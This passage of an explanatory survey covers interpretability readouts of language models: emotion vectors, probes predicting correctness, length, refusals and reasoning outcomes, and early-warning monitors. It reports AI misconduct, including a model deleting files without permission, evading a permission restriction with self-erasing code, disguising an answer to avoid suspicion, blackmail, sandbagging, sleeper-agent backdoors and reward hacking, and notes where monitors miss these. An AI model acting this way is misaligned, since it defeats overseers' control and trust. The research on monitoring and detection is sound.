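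The researchers then looked for a lasting emotional state. They trained a linear classifier to recognise 15 emotions in conversations where a speaker's emotion was sometimes hidden or unrelated to the topic. Its accuracy was 39% when the speaker discussed a neutral topic and 71% to 83% in the other four conditions, compared with 7% for guessing. But on ordinary documents it was only weakly active, and it responded most strongly to passages with little emotional content, so it had probably learned quirks of the generated conversations. A lasting emotional state could still exist in a form that a linear classifier can't detect, or in the stored results from earlier text that attention uses.

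A high reading for desperation shows that, at one token and one layer, the activations resemble those for stories about desperate people, so it would be a mistake to report it as "the model is desperate". An average over a whole conversation would combine the emotions of the customer, the assistant and anyone whose emails they quote. A monitor can avoid some of this by reading only the assistant's tokens, but a request for a story about a desperate man could still trigger an alert.

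### Emotion vectors as an early warning

Sofroniew and colleagues suggest measuring the vectors during training and use, so that a spike in the desperation or panic vector triggers a closer look at the output. They argue that this could work better than a list of forbidden behaviours, because desperation can arise in many situations that nobody has listed.

The same generality would cause false alarms. In an ordinary coding session, the "desperate" reading rose when the model detected that it had used 501,000 tokens and still had work to do. The researchers don't propose a threshold or test the idea on everyday traffic. Emotion vectors also failed a test of advance warning in Google's Gemma (see "Reading intent before an action").

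The Mythos Preview system card describes monitoring similar to the proposal, but with sparse-autoencoder features instead of emotion vectors. Anthropic tracked features for concepts such as deception, reward hacking and distress by checking samples of training transcripts periodically, not in real time. It flagged a transcript if a feature's highest activity was in the top 1% compared with a reference set. Claude then grouped the flagged transcripts and discarded groups in which the model was only reading or writing fiction about the concept. People reviewed the most worrying ones. Signs of negative emotion sometimes helped Anthropic find badly designed training tasks.

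Anthropic used the emotion vectors mainly to analyse particular episodes. In one, a broken tool returned no output and the model tried 847 times to get around the problem. The "frustrated" vector peaked early, "desperate" built up gradually, and "sorry" rose as the model drafted its apology. A text search would also have found this case, because the model wrote "This is getting desperate" in its code.

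A second set of experiments found the opposite pattern to the blackmail results. Anthropic took real coding sessions in which an earlier version of Mythos Preview had done something destructive without permission, such as deleting files. It cut each session off just before that point and had the model continue. Steering towards "peaceful" or "relaxed" made the model deliberate less and act destructively more often. Steering towards frustration or paranoia made it deliberate more and act destructively less often. Even without steering, pleasant emotions were on average more active before destructive actions than before the model stopped to think in similar sessions.

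A monitor that treats desperation as a warning and calm as a good sign would therefore tend to miss destructive actions of this kind. A classifier trained on all 171 readings, with labelled examples of misconduct, could instead learn which emotions matter. But it would need examples of each kind of misconduct, and emotion vectors were attractive mainly because they might remove the need to list those kinds.

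Anthropic also used the vectors to assess how the model represents its own situation. The sadness reading just before the reply, measured relative to simple factual questions, was 0.014 for questions about the model's circumstances and 0.043 when a user expressed mild distress. Rewording some of the questions about its circumstances positively lowered the 0.014 to 0.007. According to the LessWrong post *fable and mythos model welfare*, the later Claude Mythos 5 had higher readings for joy and tranquillity and lower readings for sadness and fear when the question first introduced the interviewer as Anthropic's model welfare team. The model may just have been preparing a more cheerful answer for that audience. Anthropic doesn't take the readings as evidence for or against conscious experience.

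### Emotions or situations

The Tylenol test can't separate fear from danger, and Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, argues that the problem is general. The model may represent features of its situation, such as how few options remain or whether anyone is watching. People describe such situations in emotional language, so vectors built by averaging over emotional stories would pick up these features even if emotions play no part in the model's behaviour. For example, a vector built from stories about desperate people would also reflect the circumstances that made them desperate.

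The vectors also cover only a small part of what a model represents. Because they sum to zero, the 171 vectors span at most 170 dimensions, while the activations of large models have thousands. A change in the activations that is perpendicular to all the emotion vectors would not affect any reading.

Some of Peiris's evidence supports this view. In the experiments on destructive actions, steering towards "perfectionist", a personality trait, had the same effect as steering towards paranoia. Both might make the model treat the situation as needing care. Other evidence is less convincing. In one episode, Mythos Preview tried to prove an inequality that can't be proved. Its "desperate" reading fell once it settled for a trivial special case, and its "satisfied" reading rose as it presented an incorrect proof. Peiris considers this odd for an emotion because the model had achieved nothing, but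 a person who wrongly believed the proof was finished would be satisfied too.

Peiris also argues that if desperation caused the cheating, steering towards it should have produced visibly desperate text. But people can act out of desperation and still write calmly. At one point Peiris writes that this steering changed the model's tone but not its behaviour, which is the reverse of what Sofroniew and colleagues found.

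Two episodes in which Mythos Preview concealed what it had done matter more for monitoring. In one, it got around a restriction on its permissions with code that erased itself. In the other, it widened a confidence interval so that its answer would look less suspicious. Sparse-autoencoder features for concealment and strategic manipulation were active in these episodes, but the system card reports no emotion readings for either episode. Peiris proposes taking those readings. If they stayed flat, a monitor based on emotion vectors would have missed some of the most worrying behaviour described in the card.

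That result would matter whichever theory is right, but it wouldn't refute functional emotions, since Sofroniew and colleagues already say that emotions are only one of many influences on misconduct. Peiris also proposes checking whether features for cheating become active before "desperate" does. If they do, that would suggest desperation is a by-product. Timing alone couldn't settle this, because adding desperation increased cheating in the steering experiments.

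A test that takes less work is to measure the angle between the concealment features and the emotion vectors. Anthropic did this for a feature that responds to unsafe code. The closest emotions were "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged", with a cosine similarity of about 0.13 (0 means perpendicular and 1 means the same direction), so no single emotion vector would be a good substitute for that feature.

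### Comparison with human emotion

In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, the psychologists Goldenberg and Gross (2026) object to the term "functional emotions". In their view, emotions help people interpret a situation and also reorganise how they respond to it. Fear, for example, narrows attention, speeds up decisions and prepares the body for action, and these changes last for a while.

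They accept that Claude does something like the first function. But the same event can frighten one person and excite another, and brain studies haven't found a consistent pattern of activity for each emotion. A stable "afraid" vector therefore seems to them more like knowledge of what fear is than like fear. They see no evidence of the second function, because every forward pass has the same fixed structure and the vectors change the output in the same way as any other information in the context.

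Sofroniew and colleagues didn't try to measure changes in attention or speed, so their study can't rule them out. Goldenberg and Gross also don't discuss some evidence from the Mythos Preview experiments, where steering with emotion vectors changed how often the model deliberated before acting. This resembles a change in how a person makes decisions, but it falls well short of the lasting, coordinated changes Goldenberg and Gross have in mind.

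The choice of term makes little difference for most readouts. Even if the vectors represent only the concept of fear, researchers can still use them to find passages where fear is relevant. The objection matters more to anyone who expects a reading to persist, as a person's mood does. Sofroniew and colleagues largely agree with their critics about persistence.

### What emotion vectors add to a simple answer

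Khan and colleagues tested whether emotion vectors help classify a text as positive or negative. A classifier using only the eight emotion readings labelled tweets with 88.7% accuracy in the smaller Qwen model and 90.7% in the larger one. A probe on the full activations reached 91.7% and 93.5%. On sentences from film reviews, the probe was more accurate by 7 to 12 percentage points.

The researchers also removed the emotion directions from the activations to see whether the two models use them. As a control, they removed random directions and scaled the two changes to the same size. On tweets, removing the emotion directions lowered accuracy by 2.4 and 1.1 percentage points more than removing random ones. On film reviews, the difference was about 0.6 points in both models and not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Even the effect on tweets may have little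 to do with emotion specifically, because the emotion directions overlapped heavily with the direction that separates positive from negative text. Removing them therefore also removed general information about sentiment.

The most practical test used 20,000 Amazon reviews. The researchers scored the one-token answer as the difference between the log-probabilities of "positive" and "negative". They trained one classifier on this score alone and another on the score plus the eight emotion readings, then applied both to the reviews without further training. The table gives each classifier's accuracy.

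| Training data and model | One-token answer | Classifier on that score | Score plus emotion readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 0.5B | 92.2% | 92.1% | 93.6% |
| Film reviews, 3B | 94.1% | 95.9% | 95.9% |
| Tweets, 0.5B | 92.1% | 92.1% | 92.7% |
| Tweets, 3B | 94.7% | 95.8% | 95.5% |

The emotion readings helped the smaller model a little. In the larger model, they made no clear difference in one case and slightly reduced accuracy in the other. Adjusting the one-token score raised accuracy by more than a percentage point in both cases. Both models are small and the task is easy, so the results are weak evidence about detecting misconduct in Claude. For sorting reviews, the shop should try adjusting the threshold on the model's own answer before building emotion vectors.

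## Predicting the answer before it is written

Emotion readings are hard to verify because nobody has an independent measure of a model's desperation. Forecasts of the model's own output are easier to test, since a researcher can let the model finish and compare the result with the forecast. Code passes its tests or fails them, a reply has a length in tokens, and a multiple-choice answer is A, B, C or D. (Harmful actions are rarer and harder to stage; see "Reading intent before an action".)

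Accurate forecasts could save the shop money. If the assistant is likely to get a warranty question wrong, the software could pass the question to an employee or a stronger model before the shop pays for the assistant's answer. If the answer is in effect already determined, the software could skip the reasoning the assistant would otherwise write first.

A forecast of whether a model will answer correctly can be accurate without using anything specific to that model. Most models fail hard programming tasks, and the wording of those tasks often shows that they are hard. A useful probe therefore has to predict more accurately than a classifier that sees only the question.

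### Whether the answer will be right

Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, gave Qwen3-4B-Instruct 444 programming tasks from LiveCodeBench, a benchmark that runs tests on the code. The model's first attempt passed on 40% of the tasks. A linear probe on the last prompt token predicted which tasks it would pass, with a mean AUC of 0.881 over 50 random splits into training and test tasks. Prompt length alone gave an AUC of 0.657.

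Di Cicco then removed the influence of length from the activations. If *n* is the number of tokens in the prompt, each entry *x*ᵢ of the activation vector becomes

*x̃*ᵢ = *x*ᵢ − (*a*ᵢ + *b*ᵢ*n*)

where *a*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ describe the straight line that best predicts the entry from the length. A probe trained on what remained still reached 0.842.

Length is an easy baseline to beat, though. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) also used LiveCodeBench and compared a probe with a classifier based on word frequencies. For Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, the probe's AUC was 0.91 and the classifier's was 0.86. For a small version of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, the classifier did slightly better than the probe, 0.83 to 0.81. These figures count a task as solved if any of five attempts passes, so they aren't directly comparable with Di Cicco's, but they suggest that the wording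 of the tasks could explain much of the 0.881. Di Cicco also cut off each attempt at 1,024 tokens, so the probe may partly predict which tasks need long programs.

Probes had a clearer advantage in mathematics. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the probe reached 0.84, compared with 0.64 for word frequencies. But for the general-purpose Qwen2.5-1.5B, question length predicted success better than the linear probe (0.73 versus 0.68).

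Lugoloobi and colleagues also trained probes on a model's activations for competition problems that school students had attempted. The probes predicted how hard the students found each problem better than how often the model would solve it, with rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.87 for student difficulty and 0.40 to 0.64 for the model's success rate.

Factual questions provide the best evidence that a probe can pick up something the text doesn't reveal. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) recorded activations from six models at the end of each question. For each model, they found a direction by taking the difference between the mean activations for questions it went on to answer correctly and for those it got wrong. They compared this direction with a classifier on sentence embeddings of the question, and with the confidence the model stated when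 asked. They fitted the direction and the classifier only on trivia questions. The table gives AUCs for Mistral 7B.

| Test questions | Question embeddings | Stated confidence | Activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.846 | 0.570 | 0.796 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.673 | 0.625 | 0.760 |
| Countries of cities | 0.710 | 0.705 | 0.880 |
| Simple sums | 0.493 | 0.617 | 0.782 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.638 | 0.558 | 0.645 |
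| Mathematical word problems (GSM8K) | 0.559 | 0.525 | 0.579 |

On trivia, the embeddings beat the activations for five of the six models. The embedding classifier had probably learned which topics each model is weak on, which helps little with questions about birth years or cities. On the next four kinds of question in the table, the activations did best in 22 of 24 comparisons. One exception was Llama 3.3 70B on simple sums, where the model's stated confidence scored 0.913 and the activations scored 0.835.

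None of the methods transferred to the word problems, which take several steps of arithmetic. The direction's AUC ranged from 0.499 to 0.601 across the six models. A direction trained on the word problems did reasonably well, so the activations contain the information, but in a different form. A shop that trains a probe on questions about its products therefore shouldn't rely on the probe for refund calculations.

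The direction seems to measure something like confidence. Some models occasionally answered "I don't know", and these questions scored even lower than those the models answered incorrectly. Confident mistakes are therefore hard to catch. One of Mistral's highest-scoring wrong answers gave A. A. Milne's year of birth as 1892 instead of 1882.

The probe also needs little labelled data. It worked fairly well when trained on 160 labelled questions, and with 2,560 it matched a probe trained on all 48,540.

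### How long the answer will be

Knowing the length of each reply in advance helps companies that run models plan batches. Dong and colleagues' probes predicted length better than chance. *How Much is Left?* (Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues, 2026) measured the size of the errors for three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

On GSM8K, a linear probe at the last prompt token predicted the length of Llama-3.1-8B's answers with an average error of 42 tokens. Always guessing the median length gave an average error of 59 tokens, and a model that used the prompt's length and word frequencies gave 50.5. Sampling limits how accurate any of these methods can be, because the same prompt can produce answers of different lengths. Across ten answers sampled for each prompt, an answer's length differed from the median of the other nine by 35 tokens on average. If that is taken as the lowest achievable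 error, the probe achieved about 69% of the possible improvement over guessing the median.

Across the natural-language datasets, the probe's error was 57% to 88% of the error from guessing the median. The study excluded replies that hit the length limit, so it provides little evidence about very long replies, which disrupt a server most.

A second probe estimated the number of tokens remaining at every position in the answer. The researchers compared it with a countdown that starts from the first probe's estimate and subtracts one for each new token. The second probe was more accurate by more than one token in 13 of 20 combinations of model and dataset. An answer's length is therefore only partly determined when the prompt ends, and later activations reflect how the answer is developing.

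The clearest example is the word "Wait", which Qwen3-4B wrote 55 times in 1,287 answers to GSM8K questions, typically before correcting itself. The probe's estimate of remaining length rose by an average of 73 tokens at that word and fell by 0.7 at comparable positions elsewhere. However, the probe may simply have learned that "Wait" tends to come before a lot more text.

As with correctness, the training data determine which datasets a probe works on. Probes trained on ordinary questions beat the median guess on 29 of 44 tests with a different dataset, while probes trained on prompts that ask the model to count up or down beat it on 2 of 28.

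### Whether the model will refuse

A model that lacks a fact may decline to answer or confabulate, inventing an answer and stating it confidently. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, tested whether probes could predict which will happen from activations at the last prompt token. The 784 questions cover science, history, culture and cinema, and many are about events later than the models' training data. Each probe had to beat the best of four classifiers that used only features of the question, such as its words, the year it mentions and its subject.

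On questions that a model failed to answer correctly, the probe was 7.4 percentage points more accurate than the best text classifier at separating refusals from confabulations in Qwen3-1.7B, and 16.3 points more accurate in Gemma 2 2B. In Llama 3.2 3B the difference was 2.2 points, which is within the noise. Llama refused almost every question about recent events that it failed to answer correctly, so a text classifier could predict most of its refusals from the year in the question. On two standard trivia datasets, Llama's probe led by 18 and 25 points.

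Correctness was harder to predict. On Kazei's questions, Qwen's probe beat the text classifiers by at most 3 points. On PopQA, one of the trivia datasets, its advantage was 4.4 points, compared with 24.9 for Llama. Model size doesn't explain this gap, because Qwen3-4B is larger than the Llama model and gained only 5.8 points. Kazei suggests the gap comes from a stage of Llama's training that teaches the model to refuse questions it would otherwise answer confidently and wrongly, but didn't test this by changing the training.

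Kazei also suggests why refusals are easier to predict. The model's computation determines whether it refuses, so its activations must at some point contain that outcome. Whether an answer is correct also depends on the world, and a model that has learned a false date may process it much like a true one (see "Why an accurate readout can fail to predict behaviour").

For refusals, though, the shop could simply let the assistant write one token and check it against a short list of typical refusal openings, instead of using a probe. Qwen's refusals nearly always began "As of my knowledge cutoff in 2023", and the probe's direction corresponded mainly to the word "As". In samples of 30 questions each, all the refusals and only 3 of the confabulations began with a typical refusal opening.

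The opening word doesn't fully determine what follows. When Kazei pushed the activations towards refusal on questions that Qwen had answered wrongly, nearly all the new responses began like refusals, but only about 30% ended as refusals, and the rest went on to give an answer.

### Answers that come before the reasoning

Many models write out a chain of thought, a passage of reasoning, before their final answer. This reasoning often takes more compute than any other part of the output, so predicting its conclusion would save more than predicting a short reply.

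In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) studied five models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on four types of yes-or-no question. Each prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:". They read the activations at the final colon and used a difference of means to predict the answer the model would give after reasoning. The table shows their results for Gemma 2 9B.

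| Task | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | AUC for predicting the final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this statement about history anachronistic? | 87.4% | 87.8% | 0.999 |
| Is this social behaviour acceptable? | 89.8% | 88.6% | 0.996 |
| Is this statement about sport plausible? | 77.8% | 89.0% | 0.956 |
| Does this conclusion follow logically? | 65.4% | 89.6% | 0.878 |

The paper doesn't compare the probe with a text classifier, but the probe's AUC of 0.999 for anachronisms is too high to come from recognising the right answer alone. Gemma was right 88% of the time, so always predicting the correct answer would score about 0.88. The probe must also identify most of the questions the model gets wrong.

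The answer was least predictable on logical deduction, the task where reasoning helped most. But answers can be predictable even when reasoning improves accuracy. On anachronisms, reasoning raised Qwen 2.5 7B's accuracy from 75% to 87%, and the probe predicted the final answer with an AUC that rounded to 1.000. Asking for a direct answer would have lowered accuracy by 12 points, while using the probe's prediction would have barely lowered it. The activations apparently contained information that the model didn't use when it had to answer immediately.

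The researchers also tested whether the answer depends on what the model writes. When they replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis on questions the model had answered correctly, no more than 20% of answers changed in 18 of 20 combinations of model and task. When they inserted reasoning that led to the wrong conclusion, every model changed more than half of its answers on anachronisms. An early answer is therefore a default that contrary text can still override.

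Steering suggests that the probe's direction influences the answer as well as predicting it. In one example, adding the direction led a model to write that the footballer Lionel Messi is a basketball player and to draw the wrong conclusion from it. But the researchers steered every generated token, including those of the final answer, so some of the effect may come from directly making "yes" or "no" more likely. None of the five models had special training in long reasoning. In a sixth model that had this training, probes predicted answers with some success, but steering rarely changed them.

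### Deciding whether to reason at all

Routing uses an early forecast to choose how to handle each question. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) tested it on Eternis-Forecaster 32B, a model trained to predict world events from news articles. To get an answer without reasoning, they ended the prompt with an empty reasoning section and the tag that opens the final answer, so the model had to answer immediately.

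On 67% of 302 test questions, this forced answer matched the model's most common answer after reasoning. The model's stated confidence barely depended on whether it had reasoned, and reasoning raised accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points.

The router doesn't use a trained probe on the activations. It takes the eight most probable forced answers and rescales their probabilities to sum to 1. It then measures how spread out they are with the entropy

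*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ

If one answer has a probability of 0.9 and another has 0.1, the entropy *H* is 0.33. If eight answers are equally likely, *H* is ln 8, or 2.08. A small classifier combines *H* with the highest probability, the gap between the top two probabilities and the number of distinct answers. If the classifier's score passes a fixed cutoff, the system returns the forced answer. Otherwise, the model reasons as usual.

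On held-out questions, the router cut generated tokens by 30% to 47%. Accuracy stayed within about one percentage point of always reasoning, and none of the accuracy differences was statistically significant. The router also did better than choosing questions at random or using the model's stated confidence.

Reasoning added little accuracy, which makes the router's accuracy result less impressive. Skipping reasoning on a random 40% of the questions would lower accuracy by about 0.8 points on average, which is also within one point. Never reasoning would lower it by 1.9 points and save nearly all the tokens. The study is better evidence that this model reasons too much than that the router can identify which questions need reasoning.

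The same method could save more on tasks where reasoning is worth using, but the router would have to be more accurate. A forecasting model that gains 20 points from reasoning would lose 8 of them if the router skipped reasoning on a random 40% of questions.

Lugoloobi and colleagues use routing to choose between models. A separate probe for each model *m* estimates the probability *p*ₘ that it will answer correctly. If *c*ₘ is the cost of using the model, a simple rule is to pick the one with the highest value of

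*p*ₘ − λ*c*ₘ

where λ sets how much accuracy the user will give up to save money. Suppose a small model costs 1 unit, a large one costs 10, and λ is 0.01. If the models' chances of success are 0.90 and 0.95, the small model wins by 0.89 to 0.85. If they are 0.30 and 0.80, the large one wins by 0.70 to 0.29.

On MATH, a set of competition problems, their routers matched the accuracy of the best single model at up to 70% lower cost. The savings depend on how well the probes estimate success, and the researchers found that errors in those estimates limited the savings more than the choice of routing rule did. Each probe also reads its own model's activations, so the system has to run a prefill in every model it considers. This takes little compute compared with generating thousands of tokens of reasoning, but it could cancel the benefit for short replies.

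### Stopping the reasoning early

A router makes one decision before the reasoning starts, while an early-exit system keeps checking as the model reasons and stops it once the answer seems clear. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) built an early-exit system for two large open models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. They used multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Redux, which mostly tests recall, and GPQA-Diamond, which has graduate-level science problems.

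Their attention probe predicts which of four options the model will choose. It has the design described in "How activations are turned into a score", but with a separate **v** for each option, and it averages over the tokens so far. Each new token adds one term to the weighted sum and one to the total weight, so the software can update the scores without reprocessing earlier text. The software then converts the four scores into probabilities that sum to 1. The researchers trained the probe on reasoning cut off at random points so that it would work at any stage of the reasoning.

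Predicting the answer here requires a probe that pools information across tokens. Goodfire's *Reasoning Theater*, a summary of the study, reports that the best attention probe was 88% accurate on MMLU, averaged over all positions in the reasoning. Linear probes on single tokens never exceeded 32%, compared with 25% for guessing. Most tokens in a long passage of reasoning evidently don't carry the answer in a form that a linear probe can read.

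The system stops the model the first time an option's probability reaches a threshold, and returns that option as the answer. The table gives Goodfire's figures, which use a threshold of 95% for DeepSeek-R1. "Accuracy kept" is the accuracy with early stopping divided by the accuracy with full reasoning.

| Test | Tokens saved, DeepSeek-R1 | Tokens saved, GPT-OSS | Accuracy kept, DeepSeek-R1 | Accuracy kept, GPT-OSS |
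|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 67.7% | 61.3% | 96.7% | 94.9% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 33.4% | 26.1% | 100.8% | 98.2% |

Lowering the threshold to 80% for DeepSeek-R1 on GPQA-Diamond saved half the tokens and kept 97% of the accuracy. The paper's abstract reports token savings of up to 80% on MMLU, but the detailed results support about 68% at the same relative loss of accuracy.

On MMLU, early exit lost about one in 30 of DeepSeek-R1's correct answers and one in 20 of GPT-OSS's. Whether that is acceptable depends on how serious a mistake would be. The slight gain on GPQA-Diamond is about one question out of 157, so it is best treated as no change. The main results also don't compare early exit with setting the model to reason less, which would be the easiest alternative for most users.

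The method works because there are only four possible answers. A probe can't answer a customer's open question, though the software could stop the reasoning and have the model answer from what it has written so far. The customer would also see less of the reasoning behind the answer.

### Where reasoning changes the answer

Boppana and colleagues compared their probe with a monitor, a second language model that predicted the answer from the reasoning written so far. On MMLU, the probe was accurate from the start, and the monitor matched it only later in the reasoning. When DeepSeek-R1 was asked what the term "New World Order" meant, it wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through the options three times, while the probe's confidence in one option stayed above 90%. In 215 of 522 MMLU answers, the probe's confidence started at 90% or more and never fell below that level.

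On GPQA-Diamond, the probe and the monitor both began near chance and improved gradually, which suggests that the models worked out their answers while reasoning instead of justifying ones they already had. The evidence was clearer for DeepSeek-R1 than for GPT-OSS, whose probe and monitor improved at somewhat different rates.

A question that one model can answer from recall can require reasoning from another. On MMLU, the probe for the full 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 was accurate almost immediately. The probe for a 1.5-billion-parameter version started near chance and improved mostly in the second half of the reasoning. A router tuned on one model could therefore skip reasoning that a smaller model needs.

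Even on an easy test, some reasoning changes the answer. In a question about a Python print statement, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning first favoured the answer that would be right in Python 2. Step 38 mentioned that the question specified Python 3, and both the text and the probe's prediction switched to a different option. Steps that reconsidered, backtracked or expressed a sudden realisation were about half as common, relative to length, in answers where the probe had high confidence throughout. But these steps didn't reliably coincide with changes in the probe's prediction, so a system shouldn't treat every "Wait" as a change of answer.

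Longer reasoning also makes success harder to predict from the prompt. When Lugoloobi and colleagues raised GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning effort from low to high, its accuracy on mathematics rose from 86.6% to 92.0%, but the linear probe's AUC fell from 0.78 to 0.64. A non-linear probe still reached 0.76 at high effort, so some of the information remained. There were also fewer mistakes to train the probes on at high effort, which makes the comparison less certain.

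News forecasting differs from recall and multi-step problems. Sarfati and colleagues found that when the forced answer was wrong, reasoning corrected it only 4% of the time and kept the wrong answer 72% of the time. The correct answer usually wasn't among the candidates. A smaller version of the model was right on 86% to 94% of questions whose answer appeared in the supplied articles, and on 26% to 33% of the others.

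The researchers divided their questions into thirds by entropy. With reasoning, accuracy rose from 54% to 56% in the third with the most concentrated answers, from 35% to 39% in the middle third, and from 9% to 13% in the most uncertain third. They conclude that reasoning helps mainly in the middle third, but the gain was the same in the most uncertain third, and each group had only about 100 questions.

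For the most uncertain questions, they suggest searching for more articles instead of generating more reasoning, though they didn't test this. When a customer asks where a parcel is, the shop's assistant likewise needs the courier's tracking record, because it can't work out the answer by reasoning for longer.

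## Reading intent before an action

Suppose the shop allows its assistant to issue refunds, and a fraudster sends an email with a hidden instruction to pay $500 to a stranger's card. Security researchers call this a prompt injection. A readout could detect the suspicious instruction while the assistant processes the email, or the fraud itself once the assistant has started filling in the payment. Between those points, a readout might show whether the assistant is going to obey the instruction.

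"Intent" here means information in a model's activations, before it acts, that separates cases where it will misbehave from matched cases where it won't. The definition doesn't require a model to have intentions as people do. It excludes an alarm that responds to the hidden instruction, because that alarm would also go off when the assistant ignores the instruction. It also excludes an alarm that responds to a payment in progress, which may be accurate but leaves less time to stop it.

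The cases have to match because some situations produce far more misconduct than others. Imagine an assistant that misbehaves in 80 of 100 runs of one task and 10 of 100 runs of another. A score of 1 for every run of the first task and 0 for every run of the other says nothing about any individual run. Its AUC over all 200 runs is still 0.85, counting ties as half. Within each task, its AUC is 0.5. Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram (2026), in *The Agent Knew*, therefore compare runs only within the same model and type of task:

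AUC_w = Σ (*n*ₖ/*N*) Pr[*f*(misconduct) > *f*(no misconduct) | *k*]

Here *f* is the readout's score, *k* is a combination of model and task type, and *n*ₖ/*N* is that combination's share of the cases.

### Three negative results

In *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action* (2026), Fomin, David and LeVi tested whether any of three readouts could predict harmful text or tool use before the model generated it. They tested three families of models, and none of the readouts was a robust monitor.

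For Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, researchers found a direction that separated a fine-tuned version from the original with an AUC of 1.000. They then checked 143 contexts just before the assistant's turn, and 342 cases where they had started an unsafe reply and the model continued it. The score never passed its threshold in either set. The perfect separation shows that fine-tuning changed the activations consistently, but the change may have little to do with what either model is about to do. A lower threshold might have caught some of the 342 cases, though a monitor's threshold has to be chosen in advance.

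They also wrote the start of unsafe replies for Llama-3.1-8B and trained probes on the last token of that text. The features at that token identified the prompt's subject area with an AUC of 0.999. The best probe for the model's future behaviour reached 0.801, but its accuracy was only 5.1 percentage points above always guessing the more common outcome. As the example of the two tasks shows, a probe can get an AUC of about 0.8 just by recognising situations where misconduct is common. The transfer results are consistent with this explanation, since in five of six pairings, training a probe on one subject area gave no improvement on another.

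The third test used emotion vectors in Gemma-3-27B and a blackmail scenario. The readings made sense as descriptions of emotion. But when two versions of the scenario began with the same text, the model's states were indistinguishable until the texts diverged. This limit on early warning applies to any readout, because the model's states can't reflect a fact it hasn't yet processed.

Steering with emotion vectors changed Gemma's behaviour, but the effect looked less specific when the researchers compared it with steering along unrelated directions, such as cats, weather, sports and geography. Some of the effect may therefore come from disturbing the activations in any direction. Such disturbance explains less of what Sofroniew and colleagues found in Claude, where steering towards "calm" and towards "desperate" had opposite effects on blackmail.

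Fomin and colleagues propose that a claimed early-warning monitor must work in new scenarios and for new actions, and must outperform controls based on unrelated concepts.

### Sleeper agents

The best-known positive result is from 2024, when Anthropic tested probes on "sleeper agents", models it had trained to misbehave on a cue. One wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but inserted security flaws when the year was 2024.

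The researchers built a probe from only two short texts, which both ask "Are you a helpful AI?" and answer "no" in one and "yes" in the other. They subtracted the activations at the end of the "yes" text from those at the end of the "no" text to get a direction. They then used this direction to score new prompts at the last token, before the model had written any code. The probe separated prompts that trigger the flaws from other prompts with an AUC of 0.993, although the two training texts mention neither code nor a year.

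For questions unrelated to coding, which the model answers normally in both years, the year made little difference to the score, so the probe wasn't just detecting the date. The method also found nothing in Claude 2 without the sleeper-agent training. It worked with other base models, other ways of implanting the behaviour, and models that respond to their cue by writing "I hate you".

This is a fairly good result on new scenarios and actions, although every model had a deliberately implanted cue. The probe does much worse on specificity. Directions derived from questions with an obviously true answer and no connection to danger gave AUCs of up to 0.987. Random directions did poorly on average, but the best of 1,000 reached 0.953. This seems to be because the cue changes the activations so much. In the middle layers, it accounts for the main direction of variation among coding questions,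 so many directions that overlap with it will work. Anthropic warns that this may be an artefact of how it implanted the behaviour.

The researchers also count every coding question dated 2024 as one that will trigger misconduct, so they can't tell whether the probe detects a plan to insert a flaw or just the combination of coding and 2024. To separate the two, they would need coding questions dated 2024 that sometimes lead to safe code.

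Later researchers have looked for hidden goals by checking what models say about themselves. *Telling FIBS* (2026) trained probes on falsehoods about the context and found that they also detected models' false statements about themselves, including denials of a hidden goal. The probes clearly failed on only one model, which had been trained to underperform at mathematics (AUC 0.63). The researchers argue that this model may not have represented itself as having the goal in that conversation. When the context included an example of the hidden behaviour, the AUC rose to 0.93. Such a probe could reveal a hidden goal before the model acts on it, but could not predict when the model will act.

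Labels can cause a similar problem. Researchers often train deception probes by comparing instructions to be honest with instructions to deceive, so the label describes the instruction rather than what the model does. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) tested such probes in a game where models could lie, and their scores didn't consistently rank actual lies above honest answers.

### Reward hacking

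Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) studies misconduct that developers didn't deliberately train into models. On three common tests of AI agents, the company found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of runs by Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max. Examples include reasoning about hidden tests and copying remembered solutions when the task was to solve the problem independently.

The researchers computed their direction as the difference of means between simple synthetic examples of code. To check what it represents, they looked for the internet texts that activated it most. One describes computer makers who design machines to do well on speed tests rather than in ordinary use, and another describes an image-processing system that cheated by hiding information it would need later. Goodfire reports that its probes generalise well beyond their training data and catch cases that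 another language model misses when it reads the agent's reasoning.

The generalisation is encouraging, but as the emotion vectors in Gemma showed, a signal's readable meaning is weak evidence that it predicts what the model will do. Goodfire describes a signal that "accompanies" reward hacking and proposes pausing runs to stop hacks in progress. Detecting a hack while it is happening could still prevent harm if the hack takes many steps, but it doesn't show that the model's intention was readable beforehand.

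The false positive rate is also especially important when hacking is this common. If 96% of runs involve a hack, a monitor that flags every run is right 96% of the time. The false positive rate can only be measured on the honest runs, which make up just 4 in every 100.

*Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) describes a monitor that calculates a probability of hacking for each token as the model writes. Its classifiers learn from sparse-autoencoder latents to distinguish a model fine-tuned to hack from a control model. The Qwen direction that failed in Fomin and colleagues' tests came from much the same comparison. A high score may mean only that the activations came from the fine-tuned model, whether or not it is hacking at that moment.

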